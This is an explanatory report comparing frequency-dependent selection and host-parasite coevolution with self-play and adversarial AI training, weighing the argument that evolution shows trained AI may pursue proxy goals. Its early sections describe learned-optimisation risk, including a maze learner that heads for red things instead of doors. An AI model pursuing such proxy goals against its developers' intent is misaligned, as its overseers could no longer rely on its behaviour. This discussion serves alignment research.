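# Moving targets in evolution and AI training: frequency-dependent selection and coevolution compared with self-play and adversarial training

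## The claim that AI training has a fixed objective and evolution does not

Natural selection and AI training both work through many variants and keep the ones that do well by some measure. In natural selection, the variants are organisms and the measure is how many offspring they leave. In AI training, the variants are settings of a computer model and the measure is a number that the developers define. Writers on AI safety use this similarity to reason about what trained AI systems might come to pursue, since evolution produced human minds. Others argue that lessons from evolution carry over poorly because developers train a model towards one constant objective, whereas the traits that help an organism to reproduce change as its climate, competitors and parasites change. This report calls that argument the fixed-loss disanalogy.

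### Selection and fitness

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ, when offspring inherit the differences, and when some variants reproduce more than others. Biologists measure reproductive success as *fitness*, which in its simplest form is the average number of offspring an individual of a given type contributes to the next generation. Suppose that every moth lays 300 eggs (ignoring that moths have two parents). If 1% of the eggs of pale moths reach adulthood, pale moths have a fitness of 3. If dark colouring raises survival to 1.33%, dark moths have a fitness of 4. If the population starts with ten moths of each colour, after seven generations there are 21,870 pale moths and 163,840 dark ones, so almost nine in ten are dark. Whether a type becomes more common depends on its fitness relative to its rivals, so a type with a fitness of 4 spreads among rivals with a fitness of 3 but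 declines among rivals with a fitness of 5.

A gene can also spread because its carriers help relatives who have the same gene. *Inclusive genetic fitness* includes both this effect and direct reproduction. People who say that evolution "optimised" humans for something usually mean this quantity.

### Loss, reward and policy

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes, starts from a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers. The model is a formula that turns those numbers into an output, with 0 standing for dog and 1 for cat, and the formula contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. A *loss function* measures how wrong the outputs are on pictures whose labels are known. One common choice adds up the squared errors:

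J(θ) = ½ Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ; θ))²

Here xₖ is the k-th picture, yₖ its correct label, θ the parameters and f the model's output. A cat picture on which the model outputs 0.3 adds ½ × 0.7² = 0.245 to the loss. If a change in the parameters raises that output to 0.8, the picture adds only 0.02.

*Gradient descent* is the standard way to find such changes. Hanada compares it to finding the bottom of a valley in complete darkness by repeatedly putting down a ball, letting it roll a little, and stopping it. Each step replaces θ with θ − ε ∂J/∂θ, where the derivative gives the slope and ε, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Programmers usually compute the slope from a small random batch of pictures, so the function whose slope they compute changes slightly at every step. Its average over all batches stays the same, however, and nobody in the dispute counts this variation as a change of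 objective.

Many tasks have no correct label for each output. *Reinforcement learning* replaces the loss with a *reward*, a number that measures how well the model's actions turned out. The model's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose those actions. A chess program's policy chooses a move for each position, and the program might receive a reward of 1 for winning a game. One simple training method runs the current policy, records its actions, and raises the probability of each action by more when the reward that followed was higher. Chatbot developers often get the reward from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human or AI judgements to score the chatbot's answers.

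### The argument from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an early formal statement of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the criterion by which a training process selects among possible models its "base objective", and write that evolution's base objective is, to a first approximation, inclusive genetic fitness. Evolution produced humans, whose brains make plans and pursue aims but who tend not to care how common their own gene variants are. A decision not to have children may be an example. Hanada adds contraception and the taste for sweet food, which led human ancestors to scarce nutrition and now makes people overweight. Selection for reproductive success thus produced creatures that want things that once went together with it, and by the same reasoning, training an AI for X need not produce an AI that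 wants X.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe how this could happen in a machine. A learner trains in mazes where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward, so training cannot favor one policy over the other. The two policies lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

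Hubinger and colleagues call the evolutionary case "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can exist, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on it much more heavily in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they point out that selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, without giving humans a desire for energy-rich food as such. Those people's descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that developers will almost certainly fail to give AI systems drives that stay in line with human well-being outside training.

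That inference goes well beyond the observation about humans, and Soares separates the two in *humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that humans do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other values. Soares grants that there is more room for argument about the claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness.

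### Sotala's objection

In 2023 Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk and psychology, challenged the first step of the argument, calling "evolution optimised humans for fitness" a misleading shorthand. At any given time selection makes particular traits more common, and those traits keep changing. Fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them.

Sotala illustrates the point with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. In a population of 100 moths, 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the "light" variant. The breeder lets all 36 light moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. In the next generation, the light variant makes up 67.5% of the copies. The breeder was aiming at light moths. The light variant also has the higher calculated fitness, but whatever a breeder picks has the higher fitness by definition, so it would be strange to conclude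 that the breeder was aiming at fitness. The same equations apply if hungry birds do the selecting instead of a breeder.

In the wild, selection on the peppered moth's colour has reversed within living memory. The moth has a pale, speckled form and a dark one. Dark moths became common in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, when pollution killed the lichen on trees and covered the bark with soot. They have declined rapidly since about 1970, after clean-air laws took effect. Some biologists doubted that bird predation was responsible, so Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in an unpolluted garden near Cambridge. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). The daily survival of dark moths was about 9% lower than that of pale ones (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 16%), which is enough to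 explain why the dark form fell from 12% of local moths in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

For *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* (2018), Walton and Stevens pinned paper moths with pastry bodies to lichen-covered trunks. They estimated that 64% of the pale models and 43% of the dark ones survived for 48 hours. Both experiments took place in clean air, so they cover only the later half of the reversal. For the earlier half, Walton and Stevens cite Bernard Kettlewell's field experiments in the 1950s, which found strong selection against pale moths in polluted woodland.

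Sotala contrasts this with training an AI to classify pictures, where the trainer rewards correct labels from the first step to the last. If human history shows the result of selecting for a shifting mixture of traits, it is poor evidence about selecting for a single thing, and a system trained for one thing throughout should be more likely than humans were to keep doing it. Sotala offers this as weak evidence and advises caution about reasoning from evolution in general.

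In the second part of the objection, Sotala argues that humans still mostly pursue what selection favoured in them, including sex, having children and caring for them, and that people limited their families long before modern contraception. This argument concerns how far human wants have drifted, and it could be right or wrong whether or not evolution had a constant objective.

### What "objective" can mean

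A picture classifier is only one sort of AI system, as an early reply to Sotala pointed out. In a game, the word "objective" becomes ambiguous. For example, a program that learns chess by playing against other learning programs scores 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. This *scoring rule*, which turns an outcome into a score, never changes.

Suppose the program can either try a quick attack with the queen or develop its pieces soundly. To take invented figures, the attack scores 0.9 on average against opponents that do not know the defence and 0.3 against those that do, while sound play scores 0.6 against both. If a share p of the present opponents do not know the defence, the attack has an expected score of

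0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

which is better than 0.6 as long as p is above one half. The expected score against the present opponents is the *current objective*, the function that the learner is improving on now. The behaviour that this function rewards at the moment is the *favoured trait*. As the opponents learn the defence, p falls, the current objective changes with it, and once p drops below one half the favoured trait switches from the attack to sound play. Had the opponents been programs that never learn, p and the current objective would have stayed where they were.

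The same three senses apply to the peppered moth, except that nobody wrote down its scoring rule. "Count the surviving offspring" is how biologists describe what selection amounts to.

| Sense | Chess program | Peppered moth |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Win 1, draw ½, loss 0 | Number of surviving offspring |
| Current objective | Expected score against the present opponents | Expected surviving offspring, given the present bark, birds and other moths |
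| Favoured trait | The queen attack, later sound play | Dark wings on sooty bark, pale wings on lichen |

Which trait is favoured can change even while the objective stays fixed. Hanada mentions a training set in which several pictures of huskies have snow in the background, so a model can easily learn to associate snow with dogs. Early in training, this association may lower the model's loss. Once the model can recognise muzzles and ears, the association mostly causes mistakes about cats in snow, and further training with the same loss function removes it.

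### Change from outside and change from other parties

The current objective can change for two different reasons. The first is a change from outside, as when coal smoke from factories darkened tree bark, which would have happened whatever colour the moths were. A developer who switches a model to new training data halfway through training causes the same kind of change.

The other sort of change comes from parties that respond. *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* describes experiments in which trained blue jays hunted digital images of moths. The jays learned to focus on whichever form was abundant and readily switched when the abundances changed. A rare form therefore has an advantage. *Tests of search image and learning in the wild* gives the standard account, in which the rare form spreads until it is the majority and loses that advantage.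 In some experiments with densely placed artificial prey, however, the common form did better. Selection is *frequency-dependent* when the fitness of a type depends on how common it and other types are. *Coevolution* occurs when two or more lineages evolve and each changes the selection that acts on the other.

One way to separate the two sources of change is to ask whether the favoured colour would still have switched if the mix of moths had stayed constant. It would have on the sooty trunks, but not with the jays, because there the switch was a response to the moths themselves. Sotala's examples include both kinds of change, the first in the moths on sooty bark and the second in bacteria that benefit from making a toxin while most neighbours lack the antidote but waste energy on it once every survivor has it.

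In training on a fixed set of labelled pictures neither sort of change occurs. But AI developers also use methods in which the current objective moves because something else is learning or because they update the source of the reward:

- In self-play, a learner's opponents or tasks come from itself, its past versions or a learner that trains alongside it, so its own progress changes what it faces next.
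- In competing populations, many learners train at once, and each meets whatever strategies the others have reached.
- Some language models train on problems that they set themselves, and the problems change as the model gets better at solving them.
- A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces images or other data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real examples, and the loss of each depends on the present state of the other.
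- In adversarial training and automated red-teaming, an attacking program searches for inputs that make a model fail, and developers train the model on what the attacker finds.
- When developers refit a reward model during reinforcement learning, they collect fresh judgements of the latest outputs, and an answer that earned a high score last month may earn a lower one now.

The fixed-loss disanalogy may distinguish evolution from AI training in general, or only from the training of picture classifiers. The answer depends partly on whether the current objective in self-play and adversarial training moves as it does among competing organisms, with similar effects on what the learners become. It also depends on whether this movement matters to the argument from evolution at all, given that the reward in the maze with the red doors stayed the same throughout training.

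## How selection works when fitness depends on what others do

Blue jays that hunt whichever form of a moth is common give the rare form an advantage. This is *negative frequency dependence*, in which a type's fitness falls as it becomes more common. Some plants show a strict form of it, in which two plants that share a variant of an incompatibility gene cannot mate. A plant with a new variant can therefore mate with almost any neighbour, but it loses this advantage as the variant spreads. Negative frequency dependence tends to keep several types in a population, because each recovers when it becomes scarce.

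Under *positive frequency dependence*, a type's fitness rises as it becomes more common. Bright warning colours protect a poisonous insect only if predators have learned to avoid the pattern. Predators remember the patterns they meet often and go on attacking the few insects that look different, so whichever pattern starts out common tends to take over.

In both cases selection always counts surviving offspring, but the current objective depends on the mix of types. Evolutionary game theory describes where such selection leads by treating fitness as the payoff in a game whose players inherit their strategies instead of choosing them. According to *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), John Maynard Smith adapted the theory of rational players in this way to explain why animals often settle conflicts by ritual.

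### The replicator equation

Suppose that a very large population contains n types, that offspring have the type of their parent, and that individuals meet in random pairs. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, describe the change in the mix with the *replicator equation*:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

Here xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, x is the list of all the shares, which add up to 1, and dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which the share of type i changes. A is a table of payoffs. Its entry aᵢⱼ is what an individual of type i gains, in offspring, from meeting one of type j. The term (Ax)ᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ is therefore the average payoff to type i in the present mix. Weighting each type's average payoff by its share and adding up gives xᵀAx, the mean payoff in the whole population. (The raised T only means that the list stands as a row, so that the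 multiplication works.)

When a type does better than the population average, the bracket is positive and its share grows. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation contains no mutation. Giving the same bonus to everyone who meets type j does not affect how the shares change, because only differences in payoff matter. The equation can describe imitation as well as inheritance, since some rules by which individuals copy successful neighbours also lead to it.

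### Hawks and doves

In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals of the same species compete for something that would add V to the winner's number of offspring. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its number of offspring by C. A "dove" makes threatening displays but retreats if the other animal attacks. If V is 2 and C is 4, two hawks that meet each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 2 and the dove gains 0. Two doves gain 1 each on average.

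| Payoff to | when it meets a hawk | when it meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A negative payoff means fewer offspring than some baseline that every animal has.

If p is the share of hawks, a hawk earns −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. Hawks do better as long as p is below one half. When 10% of the animals are hawks, hawks earn 1.7, doves 0.9 and the population as a whole averages 0.98. Under the replicator equation, the hawks' share then grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1.7 − 0.98) = 0.072 per unit of time. At one half, both strategies earn 0.5 and the shares stop changing. Above one half, hawks do worse than doves and their share falls, so the population settles at half hawks from any starting mix that contains both.

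The mean payoff is 1 − 2p², where p is the fraction of hawks. It falls from 1 when all animals are doves to 0.5 at the stable mix, where half are hawks. Selection cannot maintain an all-dove population, even though its mean payoff is higher, because the first hawk to appear gets 2 while the doves around it get 1.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once the whole population uses it, selection eliminates any other strategy that appears in small enough numbers. Write E(a, b) for the payoff to strategy a against strategy b. Hofbauer and Sigmund's two conditions for a resident strategy s are that, for every different strategy m,

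- E(m, s) ≤ E(s, s), so that no mutant does better against residents than residents do;
- if the two are equal, E(m, m) < E(s, m), so that residents do better than mutants in the rare encounters with mutants.

Pure dove fails the first condition, since a hawk earns 2 against a dove and another dove only 1. Pure hawk fails too, since a dove earns 0 against a hawk and another hawk −1. The remaining candidates are strategies that play hawk with some probability q and dove otherwise. If hawk and dove earned different amounts against such a resident, a mutant could do better by playing the more profitable one more often. The two payoffs must therefore be equal:

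2 − 3q = 1 − q, which gives q = ½.

For other values of V and C, the same calculation gives q = V/C, provided that an injury reduces fitness by more than the prize increases it. Otherwise, a hawk does at least as well as a dove against any opponent, so pure hawk is stable.

A mutant that plays hawk with probability r earns 0.5 against the resident, whatever r is. The resident earns the same against itself, so the second condition must be checked. Against the mutant, the resident earns 1.5 − 2r and another mutant earns 1 − 2r². The resident earns 2(r − ½)² more, which is positive unless r is one half, so playing hawk half the time is evolutionarily stable. In the replicator equation, the same mix corresponds to a population in which half the animals always fight and half never do.

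### Trees that shade bushes

Hawk-Dove ends in a mix, but mean fitness can also fall while one type takes over completely. Imagine a population of bushes that put most of their energy into fruit. A few plants grow trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, and the tall plants take the water and nutrients. Trees spread until they mostly shade one another. They still have to put energy into their trunks, so they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

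Suppose a tree leaves 4 offspring among bushes and 2 among trees, while a bush leaves 3 among bushes and 1 among trees. A tree leaves one more offspring than a bush in any mix, so trees replace bushes entirely. If x is the share of trees, mean fitness is 3 − x, which falls from 3 to 2 as trees take over. Selection favours tall trunks throughout, but mean fitness falls because each plant gains at its neighbours' expense. A decline in mean fitness therefore doesn't show that the direction of selection has changed.

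### When selection climbs a landscape

Biologists often picture selection as a climb through a landscape in which the height of each point is the mean fitness of a population with that mix of types. To see when the picture is right, write fᵢ for the average payoff (Ax)ᵢ and m for the population mean. The mean is the sum of xᵢfᵢ over all types, so it changes at the rate

dm/dt = Σ fᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) + Σ xᵢ (dfᵢ/dt)

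The first sum is the effect of changes in the types' shares, with payoffs held at their present values. Substituting the replicator equation into it gives Σ xᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − m), which is the variance of fitness among the types and so is never negative. The second sum is the effect of changes in payoffs and can have either sign. If payoffs do not depend on the mix of types, this sum is zero and mean fitness cannot fall.

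Mean fitness also never falls if the payoff table is symmetric (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ), meaning that both parties to a meeting always receive the same payoff. The second sum then equals the first, and mean fitness rises at a rate of twice the variance. Hofbauer and Sigmund call these partnership games. In them, a mix is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of mean payoff.

Gene variants that meet in a fertilised egg are partners of this kind, because they share the fate of the egg. In honey bees, a larva with two copies of the same variant of a particular gene does not survive. Suppose there are three variants, with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. Ignoring males, which hatch from unfertilised eggs, the proportion of larvae that survive is 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 34%. A rare variant seldom meets its own copy, so rare variants spread until all three are equally common and two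 thirds of the larvae survive. This is negative frequency dependence, as in Hawk-Dove, but here selection raises average survival to the highest level possible with three variants.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, and he called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many geneticists took him to mean that average fitness always rises, and objected that this is true only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher had meant something narrower, which holds in general.

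On Price's reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change caused by shifts in gene frequencies, with each gene's effect on fitness held at its present value. For types that breed true, this is the first of the two sums above. Fisher counted everything else as a change of environment, including climate, crowding, other species, interactions among genes, and changes in the make-up of the population.

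In the Hawk-Dove population with 10% hawks, the variance in fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.0576, which is the increase the theorem gives. But the growing number of hawks lowers everyone's payoff, which contributes −0.0864. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of 0.0288, which is consistent with the theorem.

Price concludes that selection always acts to improve fitness under the conditions that held an instant earlier. Since those conditions keep changing, mean fitness "is about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Fisher had little interest in the total change in mean fitness. He measured fitness as a rate of population growth, which has to stay close to zero over long periods, or the species would die out or overrun the earth. Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* gives a formula for the total change that includes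 terms for new mutations and a deteriorating environment.

The theorem is therefore poor support for the idea that evolution pushes a population up one fixed fitness scale. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, observes that population geneticists tend to dismiss that idea, while many other biologists still treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness.

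### Rock-paper-scissors

Even when mean fitness falls, selection may increase some other function of the population's mix. In a Hawk-Dove game whose equilibrium is half Hawks, let p be the share of Hawks. Then p(1 − p) rises whenever the mix changes and is greatest at one half. Hofbauer and Sigmund's condition for such a function always holds with two types but can fail with three, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example.

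Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and let r, p and s now stand for the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Every win is someone else's loss, so the mean payoff is always zero and the replicator equation becomes

dr/dt = r(s − p)

dp/dt = p(r − s)

ds/dt = s(p − r)

If a population starts with 60% rock and 20% each of paper and scissors, paper increases and scissors decrease because rock is so common. Once paper is common, rock declines and scissors recover. The product of the three frequencies, r × p × s, stays at 0.024, so the population follows a closed loop. It passes through 60% paper and then 60% scissors, with the other two at 20% each time, and returns to 60% rock.

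No function of the mix, whether one calls it fitness, adaptation or progress, can rise all the way around this loop, because the mix returns to its starting point each round and the function must then return to its starting value. Each point on the loop still has a definite current objective and a favoured trait.

The argument depends on the population returning to where it was. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the population spirals inwards to equal thirds, so its closeness to that point increases. If a win adds less, the loops widen. Hofbauer and Sigmund plot a case in which a win adds 0.55 and a loss subtracts 1. With each loop, the population comes closer to consisting of a single type before the next one takes over. In a finite population, chance would sooner or later wipe out a type while it was rare.

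Cycles can also make strength a disadvantage. Suppose that rock becomes half as effective against scissors, so that rock gains ½ and scissors loses ½ when they meet. The population then circles around a mix of 40% rock, 40% scissors and 20% paper instead of equal thirds. Rock becomes more common because more scissors survive and reduce the share of paper, which beats rock. *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* finds that the least competitive of three species in such a cycle should have the largest population, although selection within each species favours the most competitive individuals. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* reports the effect in bacteria, using three engineered strains that each kill one of the others with a different toxin.

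### Side-blotched lizards

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each color goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males look like females and hold no territory. They sneak matings in other males' territories, which works best in the large ones held by orange males. Orange thus does well against blue, blue against yellow and yellow against orange.

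Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported this cycle in 1996. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces their data, which come from a sandstone outcrop 250 metres long. They marked the lizards individually and used daily counts to map their home ranges. The data cover 62 to 127 males a year from 1991 to 1995. They measured a male's fitness by counting the females whose ranges only he overlapped, plus his share of the females whose ranges several males overlapped.

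Blue was the common colour in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbours mostly fitted the cycle. In 1992, for each orange neighbour, a blue male lost sole access to 0.11 females, while a yellow male gained sole access to 0.23 females and shared access equivalent to another 0.54. In 1995 an orange male lost shared access equivalent to 0.55 females for each yellow neighbour. These are direct measurements of frequency dependence, but home ranges are only a stand-in for paternity, and the five years of data come from one site and cover only one cycle.

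*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) used a much longer record, from 1990 to 2013, and added three outcrops that researchers had stocked in 1999 with laboratory-bred lizards so that a different colour started out most common on each. The team estimated the payoffs from changes in colour frequencies between years, so the payoffs reflect the survival of the young as well as mating. The estimates supported the same order of the cycle. But each colour did worst where it was itself common, which pulls the population strongly towards a stable mix. Under constant conditions, the swings would die out within about eight years.

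Hot summers and crowding affected the colours differently. In Friedman and colleagues' model, they moved the stable mix of colours from year to year, so the lizards were always approaching a mix that had already shifted. The four populations began out of step but synchronised within ten generations, which suggests that they were responding to the same weather. The lizards' current objective therefore changes both because the other males respond and because the climate varies regardless of what the males do.

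All this work assumed that three variants of one gene produce the three colours. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption by comparing DNA and found only two variants, O and B. All 44 orange males had two copies of O, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one B. Yellow males had no variant of their own, and 16 of 20 carried B. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with B turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he does not. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the season when a territory becomes vacant. The proportions of blue and yellow males also rose and fell together over 14 years of surveys, whereas if each colour had its own variant, one should have tended weakly to fall as the other rose.

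Three strategies still compete, but only two inherited variants rise and fall, so Friedman and colleagues' payoff estimates need to be recalculated using two variants. The correction helps explain how the colours have lasted for millions of years. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the system with three variants lost one within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs. With two variants, and 40% of B carriers turning yellow, this happened in 3% of runs. Only some versions of the new model cycle. One of them takes six generations per cycle, close to the five years observed in the field, while the three-variant model takes 44 generations.

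### Toxin-producing bacteria

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make a colicin, a toxin that kills related bacteria. Producers kill sensitive cells. Resistant cells survive the toxin and outgrow the producers, because making it reduces the producers' growth. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, because the mutations that keep the toxin out also make it harder to take in nutrients. When biologists at Stanford and Yale grew strains in pairs in liquid, resistant cells went through 1.91 times as many doublings in a day as producers but only 0.59 times as many as sensitive cells.

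In 2002 the same biologists put all three strains together in three environments, with three replicates of each. The first was a shaken flask. The second was a plate of solid growth medium, on which they placed droplets of the strains at random over a grid of 31 points. Each day they pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred a sample of the bacteria with their spatial pattern intact. The third was the same, except that they scrambled the pattern by pressing the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles.

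On the undisturbed plates, all three strains remained abundant for the whole week, about 66 generations. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, sensitive cells and producers fell below the limit of detection and only resistant cells remained. The strains outcompeted one another in the same cycle in all three environments. The two sorts of plate differed only in the scrambling, so mixing must have ended coexistence, rather than anything about growth in liquid.

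A computer simulation on a grid of 250 by 250 cells helped to explain the difference. When bacteria interacted only with their eight nearest neighbours, they formed patches that chased one another across the grid, and each strain soon lost any ground it gained to the strain that could displace it. When the bacteria were completely mixed, the toxin reached and killed all the sensitive cells. Without sensitive cells to hold them back, the resistant cells then displaced the producers. Photographs of the real plates show resistant patches advancing on producers and producers advancing on sensitive cells. They do not show sensitive cells advancing on resistant ones, because the two kinds of patch look alike. The biologists inferred this advance from the fact that sensitive cells did not steadily decline. They ended the experiment after a week because sensitive cells had begun to produce new resistant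 mutants, so it does not show how long the balance would have lasted.

The producers' success also depends on where they grow. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, explains that a few producers in a well-mixed culture use their own resources to make a toxin that benefits every cell that survives it. On a surface, the toxin stays close to the producers, and they take over the space it clears.

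Later work qualifies both halves of the result. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, note that the earlier theory dealt with organisms that stay in place, although animals migrate and bacteria swim. They conclude that movement can either help or endanger coexistence. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* found that refuges a few tenths of a millimetre wide let patches of sensitive cells persist beside producers of every colicin tested except E8. E8 is a potent toxin that its producers release in large amounts.

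Cycles of this kind seem to be widespread among microbes, less common among plants and rare among animals, according to *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*. One likely reason is that bacterial toxins vary greatly in which strains they kill, so a cycle arises whenever each strain is sensitive to some of its rivals' toxins and immune to others.

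## Arms races and cycles between hosts and parasites, predators and prey

A parasite and its host belong to separate lineages, unlike the lizards and bacteria that cycle through three strategies, which compete within their own species. Each lineage therefore has its own current objective, which depends on the mix of types in the other. Some pairs of lineages *escalate*, meaning that later types beat earlier opponents as well as present ones. Other pairs undergo *fluctuating selection*, in which types rise and fall in turn and neither side gets better overall. Which pattern occurs depends largely on how infection works and how much resistance reduces the host's growth or reproduction.

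### One round between a host and a parasite

Suppose a host has two types, A and B, and its parasite also has two types, each of which can infect only the matching host. Every host meets one parasite per generation. A host leaves two offspring if it escapes infection and one if it does not. Parasites that meet the wrong type of host leave no offspring, and all the others leave equal numbers. At the start, 80% of the hosts are type A, and the parasites are evenly divided between the two types.

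| Generation | Type A hosts | Type A parasites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 94% |
| 4 | 43% | 98% |
| 6 | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 7% | 28% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.3% |

At first, A parasites find a suitable host four times as often as B parasites, so they take over. Once most parasites are A, the rare B hosts are safer and begin to spread. By generation 4, most hosts are B, but nearly all parasites are still A. B parasites now do better, but they are so rare that they need several more generations to become the majority. After that, A hosts are safer, and the sequence repeats with A and B swapped.

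In *HOST-PARASITE COEVOLUTION*, Dybdahl and Lively looked for delayed negative frequency dependence in a New Zealand freshwater snail that reproduces by cloning. They followed the snail's clones and its parasitic flatworms for five years. The parasites responded to common clones after a lag, and in the laboratory, clones that had stayed rare were harder to infect than common ones.

### Matching alleles and gene-for-gene

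The example above is a *matching-allele model* (an allele is a variant of a gene). Each parasite has a key that fits one lock. With three types on each side, the infection matrix looks like this, where 1 means that the parasite can infect the host and 0 that it cannot:

| | Parasite A | Parasite B | Parasite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Host B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Host C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

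Which type of host or parasite in this table does best depends entirely on which opponents are common, so selection tends to fluctuate.

In the *gene-for-gene model*, a host's resistance gene allows it to recognise a particular product of the parasite. A parasite without that product escapes recognition. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points out that this allows for generalists, including parasites that can infect every host. In a simple version, hosts have zero, one or two resistance genes, and parasites can overcome zero, one or two of them:

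| | Parasite 0 | Parasite 1 | Parasite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Host 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Host 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If host 0 and parasite 0 are common, a mutant host 1 resists infection and spreads. Parasite 1 can infect the new hosts as well as the old ones, so it spreads next, followed by host 2 and parasite 2. Each new type can do everything its predecessor could. Biologists call this escalation "arms race dynamics". *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model*, a 2025 paper, notes that it typically reduces genetic diversity, because each successful type replaces the others.

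The staircase can also turn into a cycle if resistance genes reduce the number of offspring. When every parasite is type 2, a host with two resistance genes is no better protected than a host with none, so host 0 returns because it has more offspring. Parasites then gain nothing from being able to overcome resistance, and if that ability lowers their fitness, parasite 0 returns as well. According to *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity*, fitness costs or physical limits must eventually stop any escalation. Fluctuating selection is then the only kind of continual coevolution that can last indefinitely in a constant environment.

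### Time-shift experiments

A *time-shift experiment* tests one side against past, present and future versions of the other. Researchers keep samples from different dates, for example by freezing bacteria, and later test them together. (AI developers can do something similar in red-teaming by saving old attackers and models.) Under escalation, parasites from the future should infect a given host best and parasites from the past worst. Under fluctuating selection, infectivity should rise and fall as the time shift grows.

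The two patterns are easy to confuse when the shift is short, as Gandon, Buckling and colleagues show in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*. They model a host and a parasite with two matching types each, whose frequencies swing regularly around one half. If the parasites come from a date D later than the hosts, average infectivity is

W(D) = ½ + ab cos(2π(D − L)/T)

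Here a and b are the sizes of the host's and the parasite's swings, T is the length of a full cycle, and L is the parasite's time lag behind the host. A negative D means the parasites come from the past. Infectivity is greatest when D equals L, because by then the parasites have caught up with those hosts.

Suppose that both frequencies swing by 0.3 either side of one half and that the parasite lags by an eighth of a cycle. Infectivity is then:

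| Time shift | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of a cycle | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Half a cycle | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The first row looks like escalation, although nothing in the model improves. In the second row, contemporary parasites do best, which requires a shift longer than twice the lag but shorter than a full cycle minus twice the lag. Such a shift exists only if the lag is less than a quarter of a cycle, so a peak at the present indicates that the parasite follows its host closely.

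### Water fleas from pond sediment

The water flea *Daphnia magna* and its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa* both have dormant stages that survive for decades in mud. Infection follows the matching-allele model. According to *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic*, each *Daphnia* clone is either completely susceptible or completely resistant to a given strain. The parasite exerts strong selection. *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution* describes a wild population in which 70–95% of the animals were infected at the peak of the yearly epidemic, and infected hosts lost 80–90% of their remaining reproduction.

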